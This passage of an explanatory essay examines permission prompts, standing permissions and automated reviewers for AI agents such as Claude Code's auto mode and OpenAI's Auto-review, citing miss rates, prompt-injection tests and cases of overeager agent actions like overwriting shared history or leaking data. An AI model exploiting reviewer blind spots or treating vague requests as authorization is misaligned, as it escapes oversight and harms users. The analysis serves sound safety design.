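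The trivial prompt also makes later prompts less useful. If the fall from 17% to 5% happens evenly over 50 prompts, and the prompts cause all of it, each one lowers d by 0.24 percentage points. This reduces the value of prompting before each later $2,000 action in the session by about 5 cents (1% × 0.24% × $2,000). If ten such actions follow, one needless question about a file name loses 48 cents of value, six times the cost of the time spent answering it. The even decline is an assumption, since Anthropic published only the starting and ending figures.

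In practice, p varies much more than it does in these examples. When Priya's agent has chosen between two people called Alex, the chance of a mistake may be 30%, and the prompt is worth over $80 even at the testers' detection rate. A prompt about a value she typed herself is worth far less. The agent's uncertainty about the recipient is therefore a better reason to interrupt her than its use of the email tool.

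L has to include losses to other people, such as a colleague whose only copy of a file disappears. If an action can be undone, L includes only the losses that undoing it can't repair.

A prompt can catch mistakes, and the user's confirmation also gives the agent permission for the action it chose. The rule accounts only for catching mistakes, so a low result from the formula isn't a reason to send the email without asking.

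### Standing permission

Standing permission can remove repeated prompts and still leave the decision to the person, as long as they can tell what they have agreed to. Suppose Priya is tired of confirming every short reply about meetings with Harlow.

| Part of the permission | What it fixes | Priya's version |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The kind of action and the people or resources it may affect | Replies to Alex Chen that accept a meeting time, in a set form of words |
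| Limits | The number, size or amount | Three a day, with no attachments and nobody copied |
| Expiry | When the permission ends | 31 May, or earlier if the parties sign the contract |
| Revocation | How she withdraws it | A switch in a list of all her standing permissions, which works from the next call |

The scope of a standing permission has to be something that ordinary software can check. Permission to send "routine replies to Harlow" would leave the model to decide what is routine, and it might count an email that accepts a new payment date. If the permission covers only replies with fixed wording, the harness just has to compare the text and check that the time is free in her calendar.

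Limits contain the damage if the scope is too wide. Expiry protects people who forget what they have allowed. Priya will remember this permission next week, but probably not in a year, when Chen may work for a competitor. Revocation has to apply to calls already waiting, or an email the agent queued a minute earlier could still go out after she turns the permission off.

#### Why one approval is not a pattern

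If Priya approves one email to Chen, her approval covers only that email. She may have agreed because of its wording, or because she was at her desk and could deal with his reply, and neither reason carries over to the next message. Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that its reviewer had let through and found cases where the reviewer had treated the user's approval of something similar earlier in the session as consent.

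A user who approves the same kind of action ten times hasn't granted standing permission for it, particularly if she gave the last five approvals in ten seconds. A harness can reasonably respond to the repetition by offering her a rule. The offer should show the rule's exact scope, limits and expiry, and let her accept or change each one separately. It shouldn't be a "don't ask again" button on the approval prompt, because the quickest way to get back to work would then also grant the most permission.

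#### The rules people write

Many people write permission rules with almost no limits. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed any script in a general-purpose language such as Python. Scripts can delete files or contact other computers, so the two kinds of rule permit much the same things. If both percentages refer to all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one of these.

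Many users turn off permission prompts. In Anthropic's data, 62% of users had either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode.

OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of internal users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, allowed every command beginning with "python". One settings file always allowed a command that starts a second Codex agent with its protections off. These rules stopped the approval requests, but they covered far more than the commands that had triggered them.

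#### Advance permission to share data

People also grant broad permissions when an assistant handles personal data. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each participant answered 20 questions about whether the assistant could share particular data with a tool, choosing to share always, share this once, refuse this once or refuse always. In five questions, the assistant also asked for data that the task didn't need.

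Wu and colleagues report that 95.1% of participants chose "always share" at least once. The same paragraph of their paper also gives 82.8%, which matches their result for questions where all the requested data was necessary. When the assistant also asked for unnecessary data, the share who ever chose "always share" fell to 74.4%, and more people chose "never share". Seeing the assistant make this mistake evidently made some participants more careful.

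Many participants still shared too much. They shared unneeded data about 78% of the time when they mistakenly thought it was necessary, and about 38% of the time even when they correctly judged it unnecessary. They chose "always share" in 55.6% of decisions about entertainment but only 22.2% of those about finance. No real data was shared, so participants may have been less careful than they would be with their own bank account. But they had been asked about privacy beforehand and warned that the assistant might request too much, which should have made them stricter.

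Wu and colleagues propose software that learns a user's preferences and answers future permission requests automatically. Their model predicted participants' decisions with 85.1% accuracy. The software would remove many prompts, but if a user tends to share too much, accurate predictions will repeat that mistake. It also treats a few past answers as permission to share data the user has never considered. The software could more safely use its predictions to choose which option to list first, or to identify requests unusual enough to ask the user about.

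#### Withdrawing and overriding permission

Anthropic's browser extension puts some limits on standing permission. According to the *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, a user can always allow actions on a website, but Claude still asks before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorization. A settings page lists the approved sites, keeps a history and lets the user revoke each permission. The guide mentions no expiry date, so a site that someone approved for one afternoon stays approved until they remember to remove it.

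Settings can also conflict. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, a user can mark an email tool "Always ask". Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* warns that if the user later chooses "Always allow" for the tool or its whole group, perhaps on a phone, the new choice overrides the old one. A safer design would keep asking until the user deliberately removed the stricter setting.

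### How an automated reviewer decides

An automated reviewer can judge each action as it comes up, so nobody has to describe all the acceptable ones in advance. In Claude Code, this arrangement is called auto mode. Anthropic describes a process with these steps:

1. The harness applies fixed rules. Tools that can't change anything run immediately, as do edits to files inside the project and commands that match a narrow rule the user wrote. Rules that would permit almost any command don't apply in auto mode.
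2. For everything else, the harness gives the reviewer the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It leaves out the agent's prose, which can't supply permission, and the results of earlier calls.
3. A fast first stage answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If it would block the call, a second stage reasons about the same material. It compares the call with a list of forbidden effects, then with a list of exceptions, and then with what the user asked for.
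5. An approved call runs. A separate detector checks the result for planted instructions and adds a warning if it finds any.
6. A blocked call goes back to the agent with the reason, and the agent looks for a safer way to do the task.
7. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the harness stops the agent and asks the user. If the agent is running where no user can answer, the harness ends the session.

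The reviewer has to judge what a call will do, whatever the command looks like. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer considers the script's contents. When the agent hands a task to a sub-agent, the reviewer checks the task and later reviews everything the sub-agent did, in case something the sub-agent read took control of it.

In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer was worse at catching overeager actions when it also received the agent's prose and the tool results. It missed the fewest of these actions when it received only the tool calls, but it also blocked things that users had plainly requested.

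#### Two kinds of error

Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out of the company.

| Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous calls allowed (52 real overeager actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
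| Dangerous calls allowed (1,000 artificial data leaks) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false blocks but lets through a larger number of dangerous calls. That may be sensible for a coding agent that makes thousands of calls a day. It looks worse for an assistant that sends five emails, where a false block means Priya has to answer one extra question.

The 17% miss rate comes from about nine missed cases out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. A person eventually noticed all of these mistakes, so they can't show whether the reviewer or a careful person catches more.

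In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorized by the user. For example, a user might write "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to a project's code), and the reviewer would treat this as permission when the agent overwrote the project's shared history. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewriting the reviewer's instructions, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits.

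The tester study probably overstates how well the reviewer works, because its commands were clearly dangerous and the reviewer is good at recognizing danger. An email to the wrong Alex would probably be harder for it to catch, because the email looks safe.

#### OpenAI's Auto-review

With OpenAI's version, Auto-review, Codex can work freely in an isolated environment. When an action would go outside it, such as contacting a website, a second model evaluates the action based on the user's intent, the security policy and the likely effect. In an illustration from use inside OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed within the environment. The other 720 would each have prompted the user under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of them and refused 7. After the refusals, Codex found a safer route in 4 cases and stopped and prompted the user in 3.

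Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review approves 99.1% of the actions that Codex escalates to it. They measured this on requests that users had approved, to test how rarely the reviewer obstructs users. The figure doesn't show that the approvals were right, because users who click through prompts will have approved some bad requests too. Auto-review refused 90.3% of artificial cases of overeager behavior, including unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. This doesn't show that it is better than Anthropic's reviewer, which caught 83% of a different, smaller set of real cases.

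An automated reviewer can also make the remaining human prompts more useful, because the actions it flags are much more likely to be wrong. Suppose one action in 1,000 is wrong and would lose $2,000. If the harness prompts for every action, each prompt is worth 27 cents at the testers' detection rate. If it prompts only for actions flagged by a reviewer with Anthropic's error rates, about 17% of the prompts concern a real mistake, and each prompt is worth about $47. The person also sees about five prompts per 1,000 actions instead of 1,000, which should keep the detection rate d from falling.

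### Can a reviewer replace a person's confirmation?

Anthropic argues that auto mode is at least as safe as permission prompts are in practice. Besides the tester study, it examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is useful evidence from real work, but users chose their own mode and may have been doing different kinds of task in each, and the harm was graded by a model.

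Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the reviewer with artificial attacks, and the reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic had worked on the problems. In a test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks off, so the reviewer had almost nothing to stop. OpenAI's Auto-review made a clearer difference, cutting the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. Anthropic commissioned this comparison, and OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

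Both companies warn against relying on the reviewer alone. Anthropic concedes in its engineering post that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action, and that it can't simply replace careful human review of high-stakes systems. The August announcement still advises people to check major changes to live systems themselves. Anthropic's launch post, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, adds that the reviewer may allow a risky action when the user's intent is ambiguous or the reviewer has too little information about the setting.

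Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands it should have refused, and they don't expect this kind of system to offer firm guarantees. Auto-review also doesn't check what Codex does inside the isolated environment, and a model hiding its aims could write a request that looked harmless.

Willison responded to the August announcement by doubting that any version of auto mode could stop some kinds of malicious software. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. This is sound when the task allows it, but Priya's agent can't send her acceptance without a way to send email.

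Much of the disagreement is about which person to compare the reviewer with. Anthropic's testers were reading unfamiliar commands in a long series of prompts, and the reviewer clearly did better. A person who sees one clear preview of an email in their own name is in a very different position. Priya knows which Alex she meant, while a reviewer that is given only her message and the outgoing call has no way to tell that there are two. It seems likely that people catch more than 13.6% of mistakes of this kind, which was the testers' rate, but neither company has measured it.

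A harness that turns every block into an ordinary "Allow?" prompt may lose most of the reviewer's protection. The testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the reviewer blocked, but they hadn't seen its verdict, and a warning with a specific reason would presumably have made some of them stop. Anthropic puts sending code or secrets outside the company in a category that the reviewer should never approve. A user who wants to do it has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

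The two checks work better together when each handles what it is good at. Before a preview reaches Priya, the reviewer can look for planted instructions, unexpected destinations and unusually large deletions. It can then refuse the action or add a warning. If the preview reaches her, Priya can decide whether the message says what she means. The reviewer should stay on even when she approves an action, and its approval shouldn't count as hers.

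### What auto mode changes for email and deletion

The default now affects people who have never written code. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. Manual approval remains the usual default on Enterprise plans, and Anthropic says it will email administrators before changing that. Members of an organization can choose auto mode unless the organization removes the option.

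These apps can do much of the work in Priya's example. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, Claude has been able to draft, send and organize email through its Microsoft 365 connector since July 2026, if the organization's administrators allow it. In September, Anthropic began making everything in Cowork available from any conversation. The mode and the tool's own setting determine what happens when Claude calls a connected tool.

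| Setting for the tool | Manual mode | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Always allow | Runs | Runs with no prompt and no automated check, unless the connector marks the tool as destructive |
| Needs approval | Asks the user | Runs unless the automated check flags it |
| Always ask | Asks the user | Asks the user |
| Blocked | Refused | Refused |

The second row shows the important change for sending. Under manual approval, an email tool marked "Needs approval" produces a prompt for every message. In auto mode, a tool with the same setting sends the message without a prompt if the check finds nothing wrong. A user who set up their tools months ago may not expect "Needs approval" to mean this.

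Anyone who wants to confirm each email has to choose "Always ask" for the sending tool, or return to manual mode and make sure the tool isn't set to "Always allow". Anthropic is introducing "Always ask" gradually, so some users don't have it yet. Its statement that Claude "is built to ask" leaves unclear whether software outside the model enforces the setting. The setting also covers only the chosen tool, so if Claude can send the same message through another connector, the sending tool there needs "Always ask" too.

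Choosing "Always ask" for a tool removes a protection, because the person's answer replaces the automated check. In the tester study, people alone stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while people and the automated reviewer together would have stopped nearly 90%. Anthropic could give users both protections by running the check first and then asking the user.

Deletion keeps more of its safeguards. Cowork asks for explicit permission before permanently deleting files, and in auto mode a call to a connected tool marked as destructive still triggers a check or a prompt, even if the user chose "Always allow". But the check may approve the call without involving a person, and this safeguard depends on the connector's developer having labelled the tool correctly. It is also unclear whether the rule about files covers moving a colleague's document to the trash or emptying an inbox through an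 email connector.

Letting Claude operate the screen directly leaves a larger gap. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* warns that the deletion prompt doesn't cover deletions made this way, and that Claude can delete files outside the folders the user connected if it works through an app the user has approved. The browser extension's rules are stricter, at least as written. They prohibit permanent deletions in every mode, including emptying the trash and deleting emails.

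Anthropic's advice is more cautious than its default. It recommends manual approval when a mistake would be hard to undo, such as when sending messages or making purchases, and tells users not to schedule unattended tasks that do either. Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices* gives the university's users the same advice about manual approval. But users have to change a setting to follow it, because automatic sending is the default. The published test results don't settle whether automatic sending is safe, because they come from Claude Code. Anthropic says it used the findings to improve auto mode elsewhere but gives no figures for emails sent to the wrong person.

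Suppose Priya uses the new default and has left her email tool on "Needs approval". She writes "tell Alex we accept the new date", and the agent picks the wrong Alex, Alex Chen at Harlow. If the check works as it does in Claude Code, the reviewer receives only a request to tell Alex and a call that emails someone called Alex. It has no record of the other Alex, so it approves the call, and Priya finds out about the mistake when Chen replies.
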